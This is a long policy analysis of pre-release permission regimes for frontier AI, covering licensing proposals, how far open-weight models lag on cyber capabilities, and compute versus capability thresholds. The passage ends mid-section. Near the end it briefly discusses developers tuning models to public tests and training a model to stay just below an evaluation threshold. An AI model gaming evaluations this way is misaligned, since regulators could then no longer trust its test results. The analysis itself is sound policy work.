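# Pre-release permission for frontier AI models and its dependence on a few developers

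## What a permission regime is and what it takes from developers

A permission regime for artificial intelligence bars developers from releasing certain AI models until a public authority agrees. Governments already require such permission in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and other researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, cites these industries as precedents. Since 2023 legislators, researchers and some heads of AI companies have proposed permission regimes for the most capable AI models, and in 2026 the United States had a working, though improvised, version. Only a few companies build such models, and a regulator would depend on them for most of what it needs to regulate them.

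A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. The developer's computers adjust the weights during training, often for months, until the model produces useful text, code or other output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can then run the model. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for a permission regime, put the cost of training each of the most capable models of its time above a hundred million dollars. Running a finished model costs far less, so, as Anderljung and colleagues pointed out, many more people can afford to misuse such a model than to build one.

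Releasing a model means making it available outside the firm that developed it. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls and customers send requests over the internet, so the developer can monitor how people use the model, tighten its safeguards or switch it off. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, and no one can recall the copies. A developer can also lose control of the weights unintentionally. In February 2023 Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and gave its weights only to researchers who applied for them. According to Anderljung and colleagues, users had posted the weights on several websites within about a week, in breach of Meta's terms.

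Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the firm that built it, for instance to write the firm's software or help with its research. It usually starts before release, and some models may never be released. A rule that takes effect only at release does not cover this period, even though someone could steal the weights then.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. This definition is relative, so a model stops qualifying when better ones appear, even though its abilities have not changed. Anderljung and colleagues used the term slightly differently, for highly capable general models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale, such as letting a non-expert design and make a biological weapon. They chose "could" because a developer has to take many of the precautions before anyone knows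 what the model can do. They also conceded that their wording was too imprecise for a legal rule. The two definitions cover much the same models on release day but differ later, because an old model that can help to make a weapon remains just as dangerous after better models have overtaken it.

### The ladder of rules

Suppose a company called Larch plans to release a model called Heron tomorrow as a hosted service. Larch's staff have used Heron for two months. Last week a tester at the firm got it to write working attacks on software that hospitals rely on. Larch then trained Heron to refuse such requests, and its managers think the problem is solved. What a government official can do about Heron today depends on how strict her country's rules are.

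On the lowest rung, the law requires only that Larch publish a safety report describing the risks it looked for and what it found. Some American states have transparency laws at about this level. The official can read the report once it is published, and she may be able to punish Larch if it turns out to be false. Whether she learns about the hospital software depends on how much detail the law requires and how candid Larch has been.

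Under a notification rule, Larch must tell her office before releasing Heron. This gives her time to warn the people who defend hospital networks and ask Larch questions, but she still can't try the model herself.

Under voluntary testing, she can test Heron before its release if Larch agrees. Her laboratory might have the model for two weeks and find that rewording a request gets around the new refusals. She can then ask Larch to delay the release, but Larch can say no. Larch could also have refused the test, or offered a shorter one on a version of the model that differs from the one it will release.

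Compulsory testing without a veto takes away Larch's choice about whether to give the official access to Heron. She can order the firm to hand over the model and the records of its own tests, and can penalise it if it refuses. Her findings are likely to be better as a result, but she still cannot stop Larch from releasing Heron. She can only publish a warning and hope that embarrassment or fear of being sued holds the firm back.

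Preclearance, which is permission given to one particular model before its release, reverses the starting position. Larch cannot release Heron until the authority agrees, so the official can stop the release by doing nothing. But some regimes have a default clearance, a rule that a model may be released if the regulator misses its deadline. Under such a rule, a review left unfinished at the deadline has the same effect as an approval.

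The strongest form of permission is a licence for the developer, which lets it carry on an activity under conditions and which the authority can withdraw. The conditions can cover things that preclearance of a single model misses, such as how well Larch guards its weights, what its staff do with Heron before release, and whether it may start training Heron's successor. But a licence may be a clumsier way to control the release of Heron itself. If Larch is in good standing, it might release Heron without anyone in government having looked at it, and an official will hesitate to suspend a whole company over one model. A licence therefore works best when combined with a check on each model.

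Real proposals do not always fit on one rung. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a now-defunct bill introduced in the US Congress in December 2024, came close to preclearance. If Larch had used enough computing power for the bill to cover Heron, it would have had to run an evaluation designed by a new office in the Commerce Department and submit the results with notice of its plans. The evaluation would have covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The office could then have opened a review, which it would have had to finish within 90 days, and could have prohibited the release. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison.

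That is a real veto, but the text preserved by AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and bills, does not expressly ban releasing a model during the review. The bill did let the Secretary of Commerce set timelines by regulation, which might have closed the gap. Without such a regulation, our official could have still been reviewing Heron this afternoon with no order to show Larch. The bill also defined deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, so Heron's two months of internal use would not have counted.

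### Where the proposal came from

Most of these ideas entered American politics within a few months in 2023. Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the US defence establishment, was the first to speak, telling a Senate Armed Services subcommittee on 19 April, "I think we need a licensing regime," as reported by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. According to the longer quotation in Anderljung and colleagues, he wanted to stop developers from freely sharing tools above a certain size and capability, and to require guarantees of security before deployment.

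Matheny asked for less in writing. His written statement for the same hearing, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), recommended that the government use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. The act lets the government direct private industry for national security purposes. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which he submitted to a House committee in June, again called for compulsory reporting and added risk assessments before training and safety tests before deployment. Neither document mentions a licence for developers, and both belong well below his spoken proposal, which is at the top of the ladder.

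Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made licensing famous in his testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing records him proposing an agency "that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. He also wanted specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, and audits by independent experts. His proposal combines the top two rungs. But he meant it for later and much more powerful systems, and told senators that the models of the day did not call for a licensing agency.

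The other witnesses disagreed. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wanted scientifically qualified outsiders to review AI products before wide deployment, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews drugs, and to judge whether the developer had shown that the benefits outweighed the harms. He also wanted an agency that could recall products. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency, though when Senator Lindsey Graham questioned her, she conceded that some tools might need a licence. Graham compared AI with nuclear power, where nobody may build a plant without permission. The comparison conveys the danger well but is a poor guide to enforcement because, unlike a reactor, a file of model weights can be moved.

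Anderljung and colleagues, who cite both hearings, set out a more careful version of the idea, which separated a licence to deploy from a licence to develop. Under a deployment licence, a developer would need permission to deploy each new frontier model widely, and would keep that permission only while it met a set of safety standards. In this report's terms, this is preclearance with continuing conditions. A development licence would apply earlier. Before a training run, a developer might have to show that it could protect the weights from theft, kept a register of safety incidents and had assessed the risks of the run.

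They argued for acting before release because of what can happen while a model is still inside the firm. Someone may steal or leak it. Developers also use models internally and have paid outside workers test them, which blurs the line between building a model and deploying it. And a firm might keep a model to itself, use it to produce inventions and sell only those. They cited as precedents for control at this stage the special certificate that experimental aircraft need before anyone may fly them and the American rules for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens.

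According to the same paper, licensing is justified only for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker rules look inadequate, and it could burden developers excessively if governments applied it to the models of 2023. Several of the paper's contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, companies that such a regime would bind, although the paper states that authorship does not imply endorsement by anyone's employer.

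In Congress, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, took up licensing and published a framework for an AI law on 7 September 2023. Blumenthal focused more on licensing developers than individual models. In the hearing record reproduced in Digital Watch's *US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI*, he listed "a licensing regime for companies that are engaged in high risk AI development" among the standards he was working on with Hawley. Independent third parties or, preferably, a new public body would do the testing. The following year, *Certified Safe* set out a full scheme of approval before training and again before deployment, modelled on US certification of aircraft types.

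When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, senators asked how government approval of models would affect the race for AI leadership. He called it "disastrous" (Tech Brew, *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate*, 2025). He also said regulation should be sensible and should not "slow us down", which Fortune (2025) contrasted with his earlier call for a licensing agency. His reversal suggests that a regulator shouldn't build a regime that depends on the continued goodwill of the firms it covers, though it doesn't refute the arguments of 2023.

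### What the regulator needs from the developers

Even if the official in the Heron example has the strongest powers on the ladder, whether her refusal protects anyone depends on three things that a statute can't supply by itself.

She needs a list of firms short enough to watch. Altman treated the small number of firms as a reason oversight could work, and said it should concentrate on the few companies able to train and deploy frontier models (GeekWire, 2023). *Certified Safe* attributes the short list to the very large investments needed to reach dangerous capabilities. If the list is too long, a developer she isn't watching can release the same capability, and her refusal has held back only Larch.

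She also needs knowledge found mostly inside those firms. Matheny told the Senate in writing that assessing AI takes expertise "concentrated in the private sector". The 2024 bill had the same weakness, since its reviewers would have started from the developer's own results, with a right to ask for more material. Without this knowledge, she can't tell a dangerous model from a safe one, and her approval is no more reliable than Larch's own assurance.

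She also needs some way to stop a model from running, and for a hosted model the developer controls that. Anderljung and colleagues advised developers to keep the legal and technical ability to withdraw a model at short notice, for example by not publishing its weights until that appears safe enough. Once other people are running copies of Heron's weights on their own machines, Larch cannot obey her order to withdraw it.

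The short list of developers is probably the hardest of these to maintain, because it depends on firms that have never dealt with the regulator. Anderljung and colleagues observed in 2023 that even when a developer kept its model weights private, others commonly matched or improved on its results within one to two years.

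## Checking that few enough developers hold the capability

By 2026 that interval had shrunk to months, so anyone designing a permission regime should first check that a refusal would still achieve something. It will if four conditions hold. A dangerous capability must appear first in a few firms, the regulator must know which firms those are before it appears, and the regulator's law must reach them. Other developers must also not catch up until the delay has served its purpose, which is usually to give the people at risk time to protect themselves. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the expectation that a few firms will get there first, but gives much less reason to expect other developers to stay behind for long.

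### Who gets there first

Hacking is the clearest recent case. On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model for cyber work. According to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, Anthropic limited the model to a few major technology companies through a scheme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and judged the model a major advance in writing exploits, which are programs that use software flaws to break into systems.

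OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days later. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), ranked GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had seen. The US Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, found a clearer difference between them in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn known browser flaws into attacks, and GPT-5.5 scored 41 per cent. On a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 was level or slightly ahead.

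Anthropic kept its model away from attackers, but within about two weeks a second American firm was selling access to a roughly comparable model. A regulator with power over both firms could have held back both models, which neither firm could do alone. This is probably the best argument for requiring permission before release rather than relying on voluntary restraint.

Across all kinds of task, the leading group is a little larger. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. In the data Epoch AI published in May 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta all had models above 155. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot, scored 151.6. The uncertainty is large compared with these differences. The range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, and the range for GPT-5.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the data, is 156 to 167.

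### Whether the regulator can list them in advance

A regulator can't wait for test results to learn whom to watch. Most proposals therefore use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, as an early sign. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would pass various levels of compute. They assumed that the computing power devoted to AI would grow about fourfold a year, gave 30 to 40 per cent of it to training models for release, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions of 2017 to 2023. They then ran the calculation a thousand times with different values for the uncertain inputs. Their middle estimates were:

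| Training compute (operations) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵, total by end of year | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| Above 10²⁶, total by end of year | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| Above 10²⁷, total by end of year | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 |
| Above 10²⁸, total by end of year | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model, new that year | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The European Union's AI Act uses the 10²⁵ line, where the forecast's 90 per cent range for the end of 2028 is 103 to 306 models. The database behind the forecast leaves out obscure models, so the middle estimates are more likely to be too low than too high. But one firm may release several models, so the number of developers to watch grows more slowly than the number of models in the table. The stable count in the bottom row follows more or less directly from Kumar and Manning's assumption that the spread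 of model sizes, relative to the largest, stays roughly constant.

Even so, the table helps to separate two claims that people often confuse. The newest capability at any time may belong to only a handful of developers for years, even as each particular capability spreads from them to dozens of others. For instance, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models on a single index in June 2026. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, a level that an OpenAI model had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then the best American model scored 60. A regulator who refused a model because it could attack hospitals needs to know when anyone else will have a model that can do the same, so the 3.4-month lag matters more than the nine-point lead. Looking only at the lead would suggest that the Americans are safely ahead.

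Compute is also becoming a worse guide to capability, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less of it. Epoch publishes estimates of training compute, though some of them are speculative. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released 21 months later, took less than a sixth of that and scored seven points higher, which implies that the compute needed for a given score fell at least 2.8-fold a year. Comparing GPT-5, from August 2025, with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from the following January, implies a much faster fall. Kimi K2.5 scored nearly as well on about an eleventh of the compute, which works out at more than a hundredfold a year.

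Neither rate is safe to project forward, because the pairs reflect more than better training methods. The follower may have learned from the leader's model, or the leader may have used more compute than it needed. But even at the slower rate, matching a given model after two years would take about an eighth of the original compute.

Costs fall too, if the price of computing stays the same. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training each of the best models of 2024 at more than a hundred million dollars. Z.ai's entire revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, and in June 2026 it released a model that CAISI rated about as capable on cyber tasks as one Anthropic had released in February. Z.ai could also raise money from investors, who valued it at around $65 billion by that July. A list of firms with large revenues would probably have missed Z.ai, and a list based on compute might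 have missed it too. Epoch estimated that DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, used about 3 per cent less compute than the European threshold.

### Developers outside the law

Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot are also Chinese. As Kumar and Manning pointed out, neither American nor European rules would apply to a model that its developer trains and offers only in another country. But if the developer publishes the weights, people everywhere can use the model. CAISI's staff downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and dated their assessment 8 July, three weeks after the release. American officials can test such a model before its release only if the developer is willing to let them.

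In August 2026 Z.ai said its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners evaluated the model during the delay, and Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, publicly warned about releases of this kind. But the decision was Z.ai's, and an American refusal to permit the release would not have bound a company in Beijing.

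American policy at the time applied almost entirely to American firms. In June OpenAI had confirmed that, under pressure from the Trump administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. The White House's voluntary review framework reportedly did not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

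Analysts at RANE, a risk-intelligence firm, warned that limits on release could slow American innovation and give Chinese rivals an advantage in selling competing models. After Moonshot's Kimi K3 topped a coding leaderboard in July, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that the country must not slow AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. This objection is strong where a Chinese company already offers the capability, because refusing permission to an American firm then drives its customers elsewhere and protects nobody. It is much weaker in the months before then, so the case for requiring permission depends heavily on how long Chinese companies take to catch up.

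### How long the followers take

Epoch's May 2026 estimate is the most widely quoted. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch's analysts took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The time since that date was the lag, which averaged four months.

The test set a low bar for catching up. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in scores suggests a similar lag. Open models trailed by 8 points on average, and Epoch later found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year, which puts them about seven months behind.

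Epoch gave two reasons why even these figures may understate the gap. Leading firms sometimes keep their best models to themselves, and open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. CAISI's results fit the second explanation. On a well-known public test of fixing software, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On CAISI's own unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 42 and 78. The gap may be smaller on the public test partly because that test is too easy to separate good models, but that probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

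AISI tested only hacking. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. It also ran the models against a simulated company network with no active defenders. A full attack on the network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 for most of 2025.

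AISI's testers gave the network result less weight because they had fewer network simulations than short tasks. They also could not tell whether a model that got stuck lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. They made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, which may have made the lag look slightly longer than it is. They warned against applying the result to other capabilities, so an official worried about biological weapons would need a separate measurement.

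Later estimates are mostly in the same range. In September 2026 Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, estimated the lag at 4.4 months based on the length of tasks models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* based its estimate on a comparison of GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on Epoch's cyber index. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the leaders and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

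It is harder to tell whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figures fell between 2025 and 2026, but Epoch's rose slightly from an average of three months in the period up to October 2025.

Someone who has a model's weights may also lack the hardware to run it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up needs 64 or more specialised chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top. So the lag is longer than the headline figures for criminals without good equipment, though perhaps not by much. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. Running a model can also be cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, roughly half the price of the Anthropic models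 it resembled.

### What a refusal buys

Suppose the official refuses to let Larch release Heron, the model that can attack hospital software. If no one steals Heron, the public gets no model with the same abilities until a developer she can't stop publishes one. Call that wait the lag, L, and call the time hospitals and their suppliers need to protect themselves P. They finish in time if P is less than L, but if P is longer, they are exposed for P − L months.

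| Time defenders need (P) | Exposed without a refusal | Exposed if L is 4 months | Exposed if L is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | none, 2 months to spare | none, 5 months to spare |
| 6 months | 6 months | 2 months | none, 1 month to spare |
| 12 months | 12 months | 8 months | 5 months |

A refusal can therefore help even when defenders don't finish. If the lag is four months and the work takes a year, the refusal shortens the exposure by a third. Whether that justifies the loss to Larch and its customers depends on how much damage attackers could do in those four months.

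In the middle row, where defenders need six months, a refusal protects them completely if the lag is at the top of AISI's range, but leaves them exposed for two months if it is at the bottom. I would have the official plan on four months, because she can't get back the other three if she plans on a longer lag and is wrong.

The calculation overstates the benefit of refusal in some respects. It assumes that a release would give attackers everything on the first day, which is fair for open weights but too pessimistic for a hosted model with working safeguards. It also assumes that defenders start work the moment she refuses. If they start six weeks late, the one-month margin in the middle row disappears. The 2024 bill allowed 90 days for a review, which would use up three of the four months unless someone warned the hospitals at the start. Defenders may also need the model itself to find the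 flaws, which was the point of Project Glasswing. A refusal that denies them access too could waste most of the time gained.

P also varies widely between defenders. A browser company with its own security team might need two months, and a hospital with old equipment might need a year or more, though these are guesses. A campaigner against open release told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do.

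Even when defenders fix a flaw quickly, attackers can use the published fix to find it. In October 2026, Ament, Edelman and colleagues at Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

L needs a separate calculation for foreign intelligence services. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that, according to most assessments, China either already has cyber models like the American ones or will get them in slightly less than a year. If China already has them, L is zero for its intelligence services, whatever the open-weight figures are.

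### Whether withholding a model slows the followers

The published lags were mostly measured while leaders were releasing their models and followers could study them. Under a permission regime, followers might have less to learn from. The most direct way to learn from a rival's model is distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. If Larch never sells access to Heron, no one can collect Heron's answers to train on.

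How much this lengthens the lag depends on how much the followers rely on the leader's outputs. Suppose the regulator withholds Heron for six months, and the followers would otherwise need four months to match it. If they don't rely on Heron's outputs at all, they still match it after four months. If they can't begin until Heron is on sale, they match it after ten. If half of the delay carries over to them, they match it after seven, which gives defenders who need six months enough time. The gain could be large, but the followers' reliance on the leader's outputs is very hard to measure.

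The evidence suggests that Z.ai relied partly on American models. Towards AI's newsletter *TAI #210* guessed that Z.ai had used their outputs wherever it could, but argued that this couldn't explain all of GLM-5.2's progress. It gave more credit to Z.ai's own training methods, while admitting that no clean experiment had separated the causes. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* notes that Z.ai had been publishing language models since 2021, so it had plenty of experience of its own.

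The results for Kimi K3 suggest that followers may find some skills harder to copy than others. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together and found it far behind the leading American models at writing exploits, although it beat GLM-5.2. The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible reason. That would make sense if safeguards stop American models from showing outsiders how to write exploits, because followers then couldn't train on those answers. GLM-5.2 matched a model on general release and fell well short of Mythos Preview, which was not on general release. This is weak evidence for the same explanation, because Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only ten weeks before GLM-5.2 came out, so the gap would probably have been there anyway.

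Withholding one model also does little to slow distillation if a comparable one is commercially available. A Chinese developer without access to Mythos Preview could still send questions to GPT-5.5. The regulator would have to withhold every model with the relevant capability, including new ones as they appeared.

Theft would defeat all of this. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global problems, said after the American elections of November 2026 that the Chinese government could already be stealing weights from American firms, but he offered no evidence. A columnist in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argued that the greatest danger was the theft of unreleased models that companies use internally. That is plausible, and refusing to permit Heron's release would not prevent it, because the weights stay on Larch's computers either way. If the thief kept quiet, the official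 would also go on believing that she had several months.

### Whether concentration will last

The best reason to expect the newest capabilities to stay with a few firms is the cost of reaching them. Kumar and Manning cite estimates that the compute behind leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the record for computing power at a single data centre has doubled every seven months, or more than tripled each year. Few companies can keep paying for this growth. The leaders can also use their unreleased models to help build the next ones, an advantage that tests of public models don't measure.

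However, Kumar and Manning themselves expected more developers to train at the largest scales, and developers behind the frontier have been getting good results without training at that scale. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote that nobody used DeepSeek's famous R1 model of January 2025 for economically valuable work, but they thought GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

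Mozilla's figures suggest an even faster change. Mozilla calculates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months. I doubt that forecast, because it can't include models that leading developers haven't released, and small errors in either rate would move the date a long way. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its technology chief described the study as partly advocacy.

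The case that any *particular* capability will stay concentrated is much weaker. In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that advanced hacking models were "months away" from being publicly available, according to CyberScoop's *Intel agencies*. The same week Uren (2026), in a cybersecurity newsletter carried by Lawfare, argued that progress in open models had already made the debate over withholding Mythos moot. That was premature, since GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent on ExploitBench when CAISI tested it that summer, compared with 57 for Mythos Preview. But by the end of October, less than seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, anyone with suitable hardware could download a model that wrote working attacks on Firefox.

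## Deciding which models need permission

If a delay of a few months is worthwhile, someone must define which models have to wait. Larch needs to know whether the rule applies to Heron before releasing it, and the rule must also cover other models that could do the same damage. American legislators have mostly set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations of training compute. They could instead base it on what a model can do, how much money its developer makes, or how close the model is to the best available at the time.

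The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois all use the compute line. They require developers to publish information and report incidents, and Illinois also requires an outside audit. None of them requires permission, but a permission regime would probably borrow their definitions. If the line then covered a harmless model, the developer could lose months of sales, whereas under a disclosure law it would only have to write an unnecessary report.

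### What the American texts cover

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, compares the draft with the three state laws. All four define a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model) whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the sponsors later split the draft into 11 bills. The safety rules went into the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced in July with the same compute threshold.

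The texts differ more in which developers have the heaviest duties. BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, gives California's revenue threshold as $500 million a year, and the National Law Review gives the same figure for New York.

| Text | Developers with the heaviest duties | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (2025) | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and reports |
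| New York RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Over $500 million in annual revenue | The same, and file ownership details with the state |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | A similar revenue line | The same as New York, and undergo outside audits |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Over $500 million in revenue | Publish a framework and reports, and hire a licensed auditor |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers (July 2026) | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Register, publish a framework and reports, and undergo a yearly audit |
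| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | The same, and hire a licensed body to judge whether their precautions are adequate |

*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the draft's threshold would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, among others. The draft would also exempt developers with revenue of $50 million or less from even the basic duties. The FRONTIER Act has no such exemption, so a tiny firm that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would still have to publish a report when it releases the model. These numbers may change again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte.

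A 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal came closer to a permission regime. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that it would have required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in government testing before deployment. The Secretary of Energy could have proposed a different definition, but it would have taken effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution.

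### Training compute

A compute rule is attractive mainly because a developer can work out before training whether the rule will apply. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, adds that compute is easier to measure and verify than the alternatives. But compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk.

Larch, the developer, holds the records, and an official could hardly prosecute it based only on an outsider's estimate. So the regulator depends on Larch to report honestly whether its model Heron needs permission.

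Larch could also stay below the threshold without lying. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that a developer can plan its training to finish just under a threshold, or improve a model afterwards with methods that need little compute. The FRONTIER Act counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are further rounds of training, towards the total. Larch therefore can't get under the threshold by splitting one big run into two, but the rule does little about methods that add a lot of skill and need little compute.

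Distillation is probably the easiest way around the rule. Larch could train a small model on Heron's answers, and the definition appears to count only the small model's own training. The New York legislature's 2025 version of the RAISE Act covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. But the final law follows California's version, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains, and the definition of a frontier model in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) no longer mentions distillation.

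A fixed number also goes out of date. *Legal Considerations* cites a precedent from the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of supercomputers above a certain speed. Ordinary computers soon passed that speed, so the Clinton administration had to keep raising the limit. The controls were ineffective at best for several years, and eventually the measure itself became useless.

A compute threshold for AI can be too low for some models and too high for others at the same time. More developers will train above 10²⁶ operations, including some whose models have become unremarkable, while others will reach dangerous capabilities with far less. At the slower of the two rates in the previous section, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in two years. A permission regime therefore has to let regulators both raise and lower the threshold, but the FRONTIER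 Act lets the Commerce Department only raise it.

It also needs to use them quickly. *Legal Considerations* estimates that changing a US regulation usually takes several months to several years. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new threshold could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. That delay alone is longer than the four months in which open models may match a new hacking capability. Congress can allow a faster process, and the paper advises Congress to state explicitly that the agency may update the definition. If the law lets officials change only the compute threshold, a court might not let them switch to a different measure when compute is no longer a useful one.

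### Measured capability

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 included a definition based on capability. It covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed, or with easy modification could perform, very well at tasks posing a serious security risk. One such task was making it substantially easier for non-experts to build a biological weapon. Safeguards did not exempt a model, so Heron would count as dangerous despite its new refusals.

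The definition has to describe the dangerous ability precisely enough to test. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan to ban "superintelligence", which they define partly as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Models already exceed people at some cognitive tasks and fail at others, so competent testers could disagree about whether a given model qualifies.

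A capability rule goes out of date more slowly than a compute rule in one respect, because it covers a model that can attack hospitals however little compute the model took to train. The tests still need to be replaced regularly as models master the old ones. A capability rule also cannot easily control training, because no one can tell whether it covers a model until the model has been trained and tested.

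The first people able to test Heron work at Larch. If they put little effort into elicitation (getting a model to show the most it can do), Heron may appear to fall short of the line. This can happen without dishonesty, because a small firm may have no one who knows how to attack a hospital network. The regulator can reduce its dependence on Larch by running its own test, but only if it knows that Heron exists.

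### When the test is secret

If the test is public, a developer could train its model to stay just below the threshold. Officials may also worry that a detailed cyber test would show attackers which weaknesses the government considers most serious. GLM-5.2 fell much further behind on CAISI's unpublished software test than on a public one, which is weak evidence in favor of secrecy.

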